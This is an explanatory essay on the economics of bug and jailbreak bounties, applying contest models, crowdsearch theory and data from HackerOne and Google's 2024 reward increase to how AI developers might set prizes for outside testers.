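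The concavity requirement is a more serious obstacle for AI testing. A tester who has to learn how a set of safeguards behaves before making progress gains almost nothing from the first ten hours and a lot from the next ten. A large fixed cost of starting also breaks the smoothness condition on costs. The theorems therefore apply better to testers who already know the safeguards than to newcomers deciding whether to begin. When returns to effort increase, doubling one's effort more than doubles one's weight in the draw. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) reports that, for this case with independent private valuations, theorists have proved existence only for equilibria in which players may randomise.

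A unique equilibrium can still be hard to calculate. The same paper notes that nobody has found a formula for equilibrium effort when private valuations vary continuously, even if all players are alike, so it approximates the strategies numerically. *An approximate solution to rent seeking contests with private information* (Gallice, 2017) offers approximations for the same reason. Some theorists instead change the contest's success function. With the function used in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), effort in the only symmetric equilibrium is a linear function of cost, and average effort depends only on the mean and variance of costs. An organiser could estimate those two numbers far more easily than a whole distribution, but this simplification depends on the chosen function and doesn't hold for the ordinary lottery.

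Testers may also be unsure what a win will pay, since reviewers have discretion over awards. In *Privately informed seekers of an uncertain rent* (Harstad, 1995), each player can pay to take part and get a rough private estimate of the prize. Players join with a probability that makes the expected profit from competing equal to the cost of taking part. Total spending on effort then equals the prize minus the expected total of those participation costs. If the prize averages $10,000 and participation costs add up to $3,000, the players spend $7,000 on competing and expect no profit overall. If entry costs were private, testers with low costs would keep some of the money.

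### When the most effort wins

In an all-pay contest, the tester who puts in the most effort always wins the prize, so luck plays no part, and the losers can't recover the effort they spent. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, analyse contests of this kind in which each player's ability is known only to that player.

Take n testers with unit costs drawn independently from a distribution F with density f, and a prize V. Suppose they all follow the same rule b(c), under which a higher cost means less effort. A tester with cost c who works as hard as the rule prescribes for cost s beats everyone whose cost is above s. The expected gain is

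V[1 − F(s)]^(n−1) − c·b(s).

In equilibrium the tester must do best by choosing s = c. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero at that point gives

b′(c) = −V(n − 1)[1 − F(c)]^(n−2) f(c)/c.

The right side is negative, so effort falls as cost rises. It falls fastest where many testers have similar costs, because a small increase in effort then overtakes many rivals. A tester with the highest possible cost is sure to lose, so they put in no effort. We can work back from that point to find the effort at every lower cost.

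With two testers, a prize of 1 and costs spread evenly between 1 and 2, a tester with cost c puts in effort b(c) = ln(2/c). That effort is 0.693 at a cost of 1, 0.288 at a cost of 1.5, and zero at a cost of 2. Adding a third tester raises effort to 0.773 at a cost of 1 and lowers it to 0.151 at a cost of 1.5.

The example with two possible costs allows a direct comparison with the lottery. Testers in the all-pay version have to randomise their effort, because a rival could beat any predictable level. The table therefore gives averages, for two testers and a prize of 1.

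| What testers know | Lottery: effort at cost 1 | Lottery: effort at cost 2 | Lottery: total | All-pay: effort at cost 1 | All-pay: effort at cost 2 | All-pay: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's costs | 0.236 | 0.118 | 0.354 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.563 |
| Only their own | 0.236 | 0.118 | 0.354 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Nobody's | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The same prize draws well over 50% more effort when the hardest worker is certain to win. Effort in this case also depends on what testers know about their rivals. Wasser cites a general proof by Morath and Münster that expected effort in all-pay contests is higher when this information is private than when it is public. A weak tester who knows that the rival is strong does nothing half the time, so the strong tester can put in less effort.

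People in laboratories work harder than these equations predict. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* reports an all-pay contest experiment in which average spending exceeded the equilibrium level, although many choices were very cautious or very aggressive. When the prize included a component worth the same to everyone, contestants often spent more than a win was worth on average. Testers who share a guess about the value of a find could make the same mistake, at least until they have lost money a few times.

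A contest that ranks testers by how many models they break falls between these two rules, since effort counts for a lot but doesn't guarantee first place. Organisers can also adjust the prize to get more effort from testers. *Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* (2017) studies a lottery with private costs in which the organiser designs the prize as a function rather than a fixed sum. It proves that the contest has only one equilibrium, in which contributions fall as costs rise.

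### Sorting among several contests

Testers can usually choose among programmes. Gersbach and colleagues summarise a model by DiPalantino and Vojnovic (2009) in which players whose skill levels are private each pick one of several all-pay contests with different rewards. In equilibrium, the players sort themselves by skill, and the most skilled compete for the highest rewards.

For example, two testers each choose between a contest for $20,000 and one for $10,000, and neither sees the other's choice. The most skilled tester would almost certainly win either contest, so they enter the larger one. If everyone more skilled than the median enters the larger contest, a tester of median skill would win it half the time, so entering is worth an average of $10,000 before costs. The smaller contest is worth the same to that tester because no stronger tester enters it. Testers above the median therefore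 always enter the larger contest. Those below it enter the larger contest a third of the time and the smaller one two-thirds of the time, which keeps the two equally attractive to them.

Doubling the prize therefore attracts better testers as well as more of them. The contest with the larger prize gets two-thirds of all entries, and three-quarters of those come from the more skilled half of testers. The contest with the smaller prize gets no entries from that half, and 44% of the time nobody enters it. If testers can judge their own skill and that skill carries over from one programme to another, an AI developer that pays less than other programmes for the same kind of work should expect fewer and weaker testers.

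### Racing to report first

Most software bounties go to the first person who reports a flaw. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) model this as a race in which testers compete with one another and with criminal attackers. The software company first sets its release date and its bounties for severe and minor flaws. Then expert testers, non-expert testers and attackers choose how hard to search. Non-experts can find only minor flaws, attackers want only severe ones, and experts can look for either. If the expected reward for severe flaws is high enough to justify the extra effort of finding them, experts ignore minor flaws.

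Effort x costs a searcher cx²/2, so each further hour costs more than the last. Gal-Or and colleagues use this as a simple way to represent growing demands on attention and the rising value of the other work a searcher gives up. Everyone of the same type has the same c, and everybody knows it, so this model leaves out the hidden differences that the entry model depends on. A later version lets expertise vary among the experts. In that version, a larger bounty attracts more skilled testers and gets more effort from them.

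The main model uses an additive formula for the chance of being first. With n experts and no attackers, an expert's chance is 1/n, plus 1/n times the difference between their own effort and the average effort of the others. Each extra unit of effort adds 1/n to that chance regardless of what the others do, so an expert can ignore rivals' effort. If K is the probability that the flaw exists, p is the bounty and reputation has no value, each expert's best effort is Kp/(cn). Doubling the bounty doubles effort, and total effort is Kp/c however many experts there are.

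An appendix replaces the difference with a ratio. An expert's chance is now 1/n times their own effort divided by the average effort of the others, y. The expert chooses x to maximise

(Kp/n)(x/y) − cx²/2.

The extra reward from a little more effort is Kp/(ny), and the extra cost is cx. Setting these equal, and then setting x = y because all the experts are alike, gives

effort = √(K·p/(c·n)).

Doubling the bounty multiplies each tester's effort by √2, an increase of 41%. Total effort is n times each tester's effort, or √(nKp/c), so it grows with the square root of the number of testers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the flaw exists, the bounty is $10,000, four testers take part, and c is $2, which means that a tester's tenth hour costs about $20 and the twentieth about $40. Each tester searches for 25 hours, for a total of 100. Raising the bounty to $20,000 increases the total to 141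 hours. With the bounty still at $10,000, sixteen testers would search for 200 hours in total, or 12.5 hours each.

As in the entry model, credit that only the winner receives weakens the effect of money. If that credit is worth half of the original bounty, doubling the bounty raises effort by 29% instead of 41%. Gal-Or and colleagues show that in the ratio form, a higher bounty makes experts work harder and attackers work less, since each side has less to gain when the other speeds up. In the additive form, the attackers' effort doesn't change. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) uses the ratio form for this reason in a model that adds the costs of taking part and of checking reports.

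The ratio isn't really a probability, however, because a tester who works three times as hard as a single rival would have a "chance" of 1.5. Oyama and colleagues note a milder version of this problem in which the chances of being first add up to slightly more than one when attackers are in the race. The main results don't depend on this flaw. If each tester's chance is their share of total effort, as in the lottery, and costs stay quadratic, effort becomes √(Kp(n − 1)/(cn²)). Each of the four experts then works 21.7 hours instead of 25, and doubling the bounty still raises effort by 41%.

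The 41% figure assumes that the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. If it rises with the cube, doubling the bounty raises effort by only 26%. If every hour costs the same, as in the lottery examples, effort doubles. Gal-Or and colleagues chose the quadratic form because it is easy to work with and gives a well-behaved equilibrium, so the figure needs checking against measured responses to higher rewards.

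### When effort may find nothing

In a lottery or an all-pay contest, somebody always wins. Under the race formula, the flaw may not exist, but if it does, somebody is certain to find it. But a search for a universal jailbreak can end with nobody finding one and nobody being paid, even when one exists.

A small change to the race covers this case. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that if discovery times are random and follow an exponential distribution, with effort as the rate, the chance of being first is one's share of total effort. That holds if the search goes on until somebody succeeds. Suppose instead that the programme closes after a while, each tester commits to x hours, the total is X, and an hour's search finds an existing flaw with a small probability λ. The testers miss the flaw with probability e^(−λX), so each one's expected gain is

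Kp(x/X)(1 − e^(−λX)) − cx²/2.

A tester's best effort here depends on the others only through total effort, so testers with equal costs all work equally hard. Only one total is consistent with their choices, so the equilibrium is unique. The table uses the same four experts, with K = 0.5 and c = $2.

| How easily an hour's search finds the flaw | Hours per tester at $10,000 | Hours per tester at $20,000 | Increase in effort | Chance of finding an existing flaw, before and after |
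|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chance in 1,000 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 99% | 1% and 2% |
| 1 chance in 100 | 16.8 | 27.1 | 61% | 49% and 66% |
| So easily that someone is sure to find it | 21.7 | 30.6 | 41% | 100% and 100% |

When a flaw is easy to find, testers spend much of a larger bounty trying to beat one another, and effort grows only with the square root of the reward. Two testers will almost never both find a very hard flaw, so rivals hardly affect the decision, and each tester weighs the cost of another hour against its expected value, Kpλ. Effort then rises nearly in proportion to the bounty and to the number of testers, and it makes little difference whether rivals' costs are secret.

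A higher bounty increases searching for hard flaws by a large proportion, but from a very low level. At one chance in 1,000, an hour of searching for a $10,000 bounty is worth $5. Each tester expects to gain about $6 in all, so anyone who needs even an afternoon to set up wouldn't start. To get about 24 hours from each of the four testers, the organiser would have to offer $100,000, and the testers would still miss an existing flaw 91% of the time. When a flaw is this hard to find, the size of the bounty mostly determines whether anyone enters, and the finer differences between contest rules matter much less.

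## Larger crowds, duplicated search and giving up

When a flaw is so hard to find that hardly anyone enters, an organiser can try to make up for a small bounty by inviting more people. A crowd of ten thousand should include a few who can search with little effort. In their entry model, Gersbach and colleagues find that as the number of invitations grows without limit, extra invitations eventually stop helping, at a level of search that depends on the bounty.

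### The limit for a very large crowd

In a crowd of any size, testers search if their private cost is at or below a common threshold. As the crowd grows, this threshold falls towards the lowest cost in the population. If it stayed well above that cost, a fixed share of testers would search, so the number of searchers would grow with the crowd. Each searcher's chance of winning would then shrink towards zero, and searching would not be worthwhile. As the threshold falls, the average number of testers who search settles at a fixed value, the expected participation κ.

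Write c for the lowest cost and μ for the probability that the flaw exists. If each of n testers searches with probability κ/n, the chance that they all miss an existing flaw is (1 − qκ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−qκ) as n grows. The success probability is therefore 1 − e^(−qκ). Searchers share the expected prize equally on average, and each of them has a cost very close to c, so they break even when

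κ·c = V·μ·(1 − e^(−qκ)).

This version, which allows for doubt about whether the flaw exists, comes from *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* by Gersbach and colleagues. Only the lowest cost in the cost distribution matters. The equation has a positive solution only if qμV is greater than c, meaning that a lone searcher would expect a profit. The table shows some solutions when the lowest cost is $1,000 and the flaw certainly exists.

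| Bounty | Find probability | Lone searcher's expected prize | Average number of searchers | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 0.1 | $2,500 | 22 | 89% |
| $50,000 | 0.1 | $5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| $25,000 | 0.02 | $500 | 0 | 0% |
| $75,000 | 0.02 | $1,500 | 44 | 58% |
| $100,000 | 0.02 | $2,000 | 80 | 80% |

Even an unlimited crowd can miss the flaw, because the bounty limits the number of searches. A $25,000 bounty pays for at most 25 searches at $1,000 each, however many people the organiser invites, and 22 searchers with a 10% chance each will all fail about one time in nine. If each searcher's chance is only 2%, nobody searches until the bounty passes $50,000.

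The success probability depends only on the ratio of the lone searcher's expected prize to the lowest cost. That ratio is also the average number of testers who find the flaw when anyone does. With a find probability of 0.1, the average is 2.5 testers at a prize of $25,000 and five at $50,000. Doubling the prize adds ten percentage points to the success probability and a great deal of duplicated work.

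Doubt about whether the flaw exists affects search through the same ratio. If testers think there is only a 50% chance that it exists, the $25,000 bounty draws fewer than five searchers, and if the flaw does exist, they find it 37% of the time instead of 89%. If testers put the chance at 40% or below, nobody searches.

The left side of the equation is the testers' total cost and the right side is the organiser's expected payout, so in a very large crowd the two are equal, at about $22,300 each for the $25,000 bounty. Testers with low costs make a profit in a small crowd, as Ana and Ben did in the $10,000 example, but in a very large one every searcher's cost is close to the minimum, and more testers start searching until no profit is left.

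The organiser is then in effect buying searches at cost, and should keep buying until another search would be worth no more than it costs. Suppose finding the flaw is worth $100,000 to the organiser. With 23 searchers, each with a 0.1 probability of finding it, one more would raise the probability of success by about one percentage point. That is worth about $1,000, which is what the search costs. Gersbach and colleagues' formula for the best prize gives about $25,600 here. A $50,000 bounty would make finding the flaw more likely but leave the organiser worse off.

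Their numerical examples also show how quickly a crowd approaches the limit. In one, scaled to dollars, the prize is $4,000, the probability of a find is 0.5, and costs are spread evenly between $1,000 and $5,000. The chance of success is 48% with ten invited testers, 74% with a hundred and 79% with a thousand, and the limit is 80%. If costs instead run from zero to $4,000, the chance is 78% with ten testers and 99% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the crowd grows.

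So the prospect of certain success depends on having people who would search for almost no reward. Gersbach and colleagues think it more plausible that even very able searchers have to put in some effort, but they allow that enjoyment or reputation could fully offset that effort. Enough people may try jailbreaking AI models for fun to make this realistic for flaws that are easy to find, but it seems less likely for a universal jailbreak that takes weeks of work.

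### When extra invitations backfire

Before a crowd gets close to the limit, adding a tester can make success less likely, because the others search less, which can outweigh the newcomer's contribution.

In one example from Gersbach and colleagues, again converted to dollars, the prize is $10,000 and anyone who searches finds the flaw. Testers' costs go up to $10,000 and are concentrated near that maximum, with only 12% below $9,000. With two testers, each searches if their cost is below $9,151, which happens 17% of the time, and the probability of success is 31.1%. With four, the threshold falls to $8,828, each searches 8% of the time, and the probability of success falls to 29.2%. It takes at least nine testers to do better than two.

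They also give a general condition. Let y be the chance that one invited tester searches and finds the flaw, and let ε be the percentage by which the share of testers who search rises when the threshold rises by 1%. A slightly larger crowd raises the success probability, or at least doesn't lower it, exactly when

(1 − y)·ln[1/(1 − y)] / y ≥ ε/(1 + ε).

The left side is close to one when y is small. If costs are spread evenly upwards from zero, ε is 1 and the condition holds whenever y is below about 71%. In the bunched example, ε is 20 and the condition holds whenever y is below about 9%. Since y can't exceed the find probability, a larger crowd never hurts in that example if the flaw is hard enough that a searcher finds it less than 9% of the time. Gersbach and colleagues prove that such a cutoff always exists under a mild condition on how costs are distributed. Organisers looking for universal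 jailbreaks can probably ignore the risk that a larger crowd hurts.

The result in the bunched example also depends on both testers following the same plan. Like the earlier $20,000 example, it has lopsided equilibria in which one tester searches at almost any cost, the others stay out, and the probability of success is almost 100%. The two percentage points lost to crowding are trivial compared with the gap in success probability between those equilibria and the symmetric one.

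### Adding a paid tester

An organiser can also add someone who searches regardless of the cost, because the organiser pays for their time. Gersbach and colleagues call this person an expert but don't assume any special skill. The expert competes for the bounty on equal terms with everyone else, and the crowd knows how likely the expert is to find a failure.

The crowd responds by searching less. In the $10,000 example with a find probability of 0.5, Ana and Ben each had a threshold of $4,444, and their combined chance of success was 40%. If the organiser adds a paid tester who is as good as they are, their thresholds fall to $3,462 and their combined chance falls to 32%. The overall chance, including the paid tester, still rises to 66%, but it would have been 70% if Ana and Ben had kept searching as before.

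A weaker paid tester can add as little as another invitation would. Gersbach and colleagues show that the two have exactly the same effect when the paid tester's skill equals the probability that an additional invited tester would search and find the flaw, which is 20% in the Ana and Ben example. If another invitation would lower the success probability, so would such a paid tester.

In a very large crowd, the rule for dividing the prize matters more than the paid tester's skill. The table extends their model to the $25,000 bounty, using a find probability of 0.1. In that case, the crowd alone succeeds 89% of the time.

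| What happens to the bounty | Success with a paid tester who finds the flaw 10% of the time | Success with one who finds it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The paid tester competes for it equally | 89% | 90% |
| The organiser keeps it if the paid tester finds the flaw | 87% | 69% |
| The crowd gets it for any find, even if the paid tester also finds the flaw | 90% | 95% |

When the paid tester competes equally, the crowd withdraws almost as much search as the paid tester adds. The second rule is worse, because the crowd responds to a good paid tester as it would to a high chance that the flaw doesn't exist. With the 50% tester, the average number of searchers in the crowd falls from 22 to fewer than five. An organiser that employs strong testers and refuses to pay for anything they have already found could therefore find less than it would without them. The third rule doesn't change the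 crowd's incentives, but the organiser sometimes pays for information it already has.

These figures assume that outsiders know how good the paid tester is. Outsiders who knew nothing about the paid tester would search as before, at least until too many of their reports were rejected.

### Searching the same places

In the entry model, each searcher has an independent chance of success, but testers who read the same papers and use the same tools are likely to try the same things. Suppose there is a 50% chance that commonly known methods can find the flaw. If so, each searcher finds it with probability 0.2; otherwise, nobody does. Each searcher's average chance of finding it is still 0.1, but the $25,000 bounty now draws only 11 searchers, and the probability that at least one of them finds the flaw is 45% instead of 89%.

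Theorists study this problem with search games, in which players choose where to look for a hidden object. Korman and Rodeh, in *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players*, place a treasure in one of several boxes, and everyone knows how likely each box is to hold it. A fixed number of searchers open boxes over several rounds without seeing which ones the others have opened. If ten boxes are equally likely and each of ten searchers has time for one, a coordinated team always finds the treasure, while ten people who each pick a box at random find it 65% of the time.

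The rule for rewarding simultaneous finds affects how widely people spread out their search. Korman and Rodeh compare a sharing rule, which divides the prize among those who find the treasure at the same time, with an exclusive rule, which pays none of them. An ordinary bounty that goes to one of them at random has the same effect on average as sharing.

Suppose a flaw has a 70% chance of being in one part of a system and a 30% chance of being in another, and two testers can each examine one part. Under sharing, both examine the likelier part, because a 70% chance of half the reward is worth more than a 30% chance of all of it. They therefore find the flaw 70% of the time. In one equilibrium under the exclusive rule, each tester examines the likelier part 70% of the time, and they find the flaw 79% of the time. In other equilibria under that rule, they examine different parts and always find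 it.

Korman and Rodeh measure the loss from selfish search by dividing the success probability of the best coordinated plan by that of the worst equilibrium. Under the exclusive rule, this ratio is at most about 1.58, so selfish searchers succeed at least 63% as often as a coordinated team. Korman and Rodeh prove that no other reward rule that treats searchers alike guarantees a lower ratio. Under the sharing rule, the ratio is at most 2.

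But their searchers take part whatever the rule is. If people can stay out, many will under the exclusive rule. In the large-crowd example, paying the $25,000 only to a sole finder would cut the average number of searchers from 22 to nine and the probability of success from 89% to 60%. The exclusive rule therefore suits a fixed team better than an open bounty.

Paying for duplicates is no better at raising success. Gersbach and colleagues prove that, if the equilibrium is unique, offering a fixed total as a single prize leads to more search than splitting it to reward second and later finders too. If Ana and Ben could each earn $5,000 for finding the flaw, instead of competing for $10,000, the chance that at least one of them finds it would fall from 40% to 23%. The organiser's expected payout would also fall, from $3,951 to $1,250, but a single prize of about $5,300 would produce as much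 search as the two $5,000 prizes for the same expected payout.

An organiser could instead assign each tester an area to search, but if a tester drops out, nobody covers their area. Korman and Rodeh prefer to suggest the same randomised plan to everybody, so that no box depends on a single person. Under sharing, a plan that is an equilibrium for 100 searchers is still nearly an equilibrium if 110 take part, since nobody can gain more than 10% by departing from it.

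### Giving up because nobody has reported

So far, testers have made one decision and learned nothing along the way. In a longer search, they learn from the absence of reports. If a flaw existed and many people were looking for it, somebody would probably have reported it by now, so each day without a report makes the flaw less likely to exist.

Mayskaya and Nikandrova (2023), in *The Dark Side of Transparency*, build a model around this inference. Their main example is a government that may have something to hide and the journalists who look for it, but the rules closely resemble those of a bounty. The first person to report a damaging story wins a prize. Seekers give up time for as long as they search. They see any published report, but not whether the others are still looking. A seeker who establishes that there is no damaging story doesn't report this, because doing so earns nothing.

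To apply this to a flaw, let a be the rate per hour at which one tester finds an existing flaw, and b the rate at which one tester establishes that no flaw exists. If n testers are searching and p is a tester's belief that the flaw exists, then as long as nothing turns up, p changes at the rate

−(na − b)·p·(1 − p).

A tester stops when the expected prize from another hour of searching no longer exceeds the cost of that hour. Suppose the bounty is $10,000, an hour costs $20, a is 0.01, and every tester starts with a belief p of 50% that the flaw exists. An hour of searching is then worth $100 times p, so testers give up when p falls to 20%. The table shows how often they find a flaw that exists.

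| Number of testers | Hours each if nobody can rule the flaw out (b = 0) | Success | Hours each if a tester can (b = 0.005) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 75% | 277 | 94% |
| 2 | 69 | 75% | 92 | 84% |
| 10 | 14 | 75% | 15 | 77% |

The size of the crowd makes no difference when b is zero, because ten testers give up ten times as fast as one, but a larger crowd does worse when b is above zero. A lone tester who hasn't managed to rule the flaw out takes some encouragement from that and keeps going. A tester with many rivals can't tell whether they have ruled the flaw out or just haven't found it, and their silence quickly becomes discouraging.

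Mayskaya and Nikandrova find that a government may therefore best keep its secret by opening its files to everyone. They compare this to Tutankhamun's tomb, which stayed hidden while people assumed there was nothing left to find in the Valley of the Kings.

The first pair of columns applies better to AI models, since a tester can hardly ever prove that a model has no universal jailbreak. In that case, adding testers wouldn't change the total amount of search, but it would make the search faster, which is valuable if the model may soon change. Suppose b is zero and the developer replaces the model after a random time that averages 100 hours of each tester's work. One tester then finds an existing flaw in time in 47% of cases, and ten testers do so in 71%. Mayskaya and Nikandrova likewise find that a larger audience uncovers more when stories go out of date quickly.

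A lack of reported flaws should also discourage testers only if they would have heard about any that were found. Many software bounty hunters practise responsible disclosure, letting the company fix a flaw before they publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether a programme has received many reports or none. This confidentiality protects testers from this kind of pessimism, but it makes them more likely to spend weeks on a flaw that someone has already reported. An organiser could also keep testers searching by planting a flaw that they know exists.

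### Finds per tester and moves to new programmes

Most evidence on how real crowds behave comes from ordinary software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne paid from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016. Finds usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A programme ten times as old therefore gets finds at about 40% of the rate. But Twitter's programme received finds at a nearly constant rate, and finds in the programme of the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

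The decline could mean that testers had run out of easy flaws, grown pessimistic, or found something better to do. Money alone doesn't explain it, since flaws found later earned higher rewards on average.

Within a single programme, few testers find many flaws. The frequency of a tester's kth find falls as k^−1.85, so tenth finds are only about 1.4% as common as first ones. A tester's total reward grows as k^1.40, too slowly to make up for this. Maillart and colleagues multiply the two to get an expected payoff that shrinks as k^−0.45. When they follow testers across all programmes, the frequency of later finds falls more slowly, total reward grows as k^1.24, and the expected payoff rises slightly, as k^0.19. They conclude that testers do better by spreading their work over several programmes.

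The figures don't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. Maillart and colleagues have no data on hours or costs. Tenth finds might also be far rarer than first finds because many testers are able to find one flaw and only a few are able to find ten. Measuring diminishing returns for a given tester would require data on how long that tester searched between finds.

They also report that the number of finds rises slightly more than in proportion to the number of testers. The exponent is 1.10, with a standard error of about 0.03, so a programme with twice as many testers has about 2.14 times as many finds. This doesn't rule out harmful crowding, because programmes with more flaws probably attract more testers, and reward data leave out testers who searched and found nothing.

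New programmes seem to draw testers away from existing ones. Using 1,212 monthly observations, Maillart and colleagues estimate that each programme launched in a given month is associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month, with a standard error of 0.3. Newer programmes lose the most reports, the reverse of what the researchers expected. When they control for fixed differences between programmes, the estimated loss is again about 1.2 reports for a programme that has just started, but it shrinks with age and disappears at around 16 months. Perhaps the testers most inclined to move have already left older programmes. The evidence that higher bounties at new programmes draw more reports away is weaker, and reaches only marginal statistical significance in one of three specifications.

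Maillart and colleagues advise organisers to recruit new testers instead of trying to keep those who have already done well, and to publicise major updates, when there are new flaws to find. Both suggestions make sense if each tester has a limited set of ideas. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of a major update would be a new model or a new set of safeguards.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought a sudden inflow of testers to bounty work, which *The Simple Economics of an External Shock on a Crowdsourced "Bug Bounty Platform"* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) connects with a rise in duplicate reports. The large-crowd model also predicts more duplicates if the pandemic left people with less to give up by searching. In the $25,000 example, lowering the lowest cost from $1,000 to $500 raises the average number of searchers from 22 to 50 and the success probability from 89% to 99%. It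 also doubles the average number of testers who find the same flaw, from 2.5 to 5, and only one of them gets paid.

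## How search responds to higher rewards

A higher prize attracts testers who would otherwise have stayed out, but the organiser also pays it to testers who would have searched for a smaller one. In the *Crowdsearch* model, a find is worth W to the organiser, who pays the prize V whenever the testers succeed. The organiser's expected gain is (W − V) times the probability of success, so raising the prize makes success more likely but reduces the gain from each success.

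With a prize of $10,000, Ana and Ben each search if their cost is at most $4,444, and at least one of them finds the flaw 40% of the time. A $20,000 prize raises the cost limit to $8,000 and the chance of finding the flaw to 64%. The expected payout more than triples, from $3,951 to $12,800, because the organiser pays twice as much each time and pays more often. The extra $8,849 raises the chance of a find by 24 percentage points, so doubling the prize makes sense only if a find is worth more than about $36,000.

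### The organiser's best prize

Gersbach and colleagues work out the best prize by choosing a threshold first. All searchers have the same chance of winning, and a tester at the threshold just breaks even, so the average payout is the threshold multiplied by the average number of searchers. If f is the density of costs, the best threshold c* satisfies

c* = Wq[1 − qF(c*)]^(n−1) − F(c*)/f(c*).

The first term on the right is the value of one more search to the organiser, given the chance that someone else finds the flaw anyway. The second term reflects the higher expected reward that goes to testers with lower costs, who would have searched without the increase. If a find is worth $20,000, the organiser should offer Ana and Ben a prize of $8,889, which gives a threshold of $4,000 and a success probability of 36%. If a find is worth $40,000, the best prize is $16,000 and the success probability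 is 56%.

An organiser who doesn't know how costs vary can express the same trade-off using an elasticity, ε, the percentage by which the success probability rises when the prize rises by 1%. When the organiser raises the prize slightly, each additional find costs V(1 + 1/ε), which is the prize V plus V/ε for the increase paid on finds that would have happened anyway. The organiser should keep raising the prize until that cost reaches W, the value of a find. At a prize of $8,889, ε is 0.8 and one more find costs $20,000, which equals W.

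The same formula works for a programme that receives reports of many flaws, where ε is the supply elasticity, the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the reward. One more flaw costs the programme twice the current reward if the elasticity is 1, and six times the current reward if it is 0.2.

In general, Gersbach and colleagues find that a harder flaw or a larger crowd can push the best prize either way. For a very large crowd they get a definite formula. If m is the lowest cost in the population, the best prize approaches

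W·m·ln(Wq/m) / (Wq − m),

and the success probability at that prize works out as 1 − m/(Wq). In the earlier example, with a find worth $100,000 and a lowest cost of $1,000, the best prize of about $25,600 gives a 90% success probability. If the find probability is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the best prize rises to about $69,300 and the testers succeed only half the time. At 0.01 or below, no prize that attracts anyone is worth offering. The best prize therefore climbs as a flaw gets harder to find, until the organiser does better to offer nothing.

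The model leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw. *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-effective?* summarises another game-theoretic model, which also includes the damage from attacks and the costs of responding to reports and patching flaws. In that model, a larger or more efficient crowd doesn't necessarily reduce total costs. Whether it does depends partly on how well the organisation can patch. An organiser with a long backlog of unfixed flaws should probably value the next one less, and so offer less for it.

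### One prize or several

Splitting a fixed sum among several finders reduces search, as it did when Ana and Ben could each earn $5,000. This happens because a tester who finds the flaw always has some chance at the first prize, but can win a second prize only if someone else finds the flaw too. Gersbach and colleagues show that, when the equilibrium is unique, equal prizes for every possible finder produce the least search.

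The organiser doesn't always want as much search as possible, because it has to pay for it. In an example from Gersbach and colleagues, converted here to dollars, a find is worth $20,000, two testers have search costs spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and anyone who searches finds the flaw. Gersbach and colleagues compare the first two rows of the table, and the other two follow from their formulas.

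| Prizes | Cost threshold | Success probability | Expected payout | Organiser's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $6,667 | 89% | $8,889 | $8,889 |
| $7,500 and $2,500 | $6,000 | 84% | $7,200 | $9,600 |
| $5,000 and $5,000 | $5,000 | 75% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $6,667 | $5,000 | 75% | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Dividing the $10,000 helps because that sum is too much to pay for this flaw, and the organiser keeps the second prize unless both testers succeed. A single prize of $6,667 has the same effect, so splitting is useful only to an organiser who has already committed to a total, as contest organisers often do. Even then, a single prize is best if the find is valuable enough (at least $40,000 in this example). Developers presumably value the discovery of a universal jailbreak at far more than they pay for it, so the argument for splitting is weak in that case.

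### Google's increase of July 2024

The best evidence on how higher rewards affect the search for flaws comes from Google's main bounty programme, where rewards had hardly changed since 2013. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for the most serious flaws, such as those that let an attacker run commands on its servers, from $31,337 to $101,010. It left rewards for the least important products unchanged.

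Wang and colleagues count 957 confirmed vulnerabilities, after merging duplicates, that 487 testers reported to this programme between January 2023 and December 2024. They compare these with 367 vulnerabilities that 199 testers reported to two other Google programmes, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software, whose reward tables did not change. They exclude vulnerabilities connected with special grants and invitation-only events. This probably makes the response look smaller, because an event and a grant late in 2024 drew top testers away from the ordinary programme.

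Wang and colleagues also sort the flaws by tier, severity and merit, and these categories overlap. The tier depends on the affected product, and the top tier covers products with global impact. Severity describes the attack itself, and reviewers mark exceptional reports as high-merit. The table's monthly figures for the three valuable kinds of flaw are calculated from the shares the paper reports.

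| Kind of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Supply elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09–0.45 |
| Top tier | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20–32.44 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.6 | 1.34 | 0.36–5.39 |
| High or critical severity | 10.0 | 15.7 | 0.24 | 0.08–0.58 |

The elasticities compare the rise in the number of flaws per month with the rise in the average amount Google paid for one. Over all flaws, the average payment rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, and the number of flaws per month rose by 37%. The square-root rule from the race model would predict 66% more effort. If finds rise in line with effort, that prediction is within the interval.

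The top-tier figure has a wide interval because it is based on very few flaws, about six in the 18 months before the change and twenty in the six months after it. But even the lower end, 2.20, means that top-tier flaws increased much more than in proportion to pay. The high-merit interval includes values on both sides of 1, so high-merit reports may have risen either more or less than in proportion. High-severity flaws clearly rose less than in proportion.

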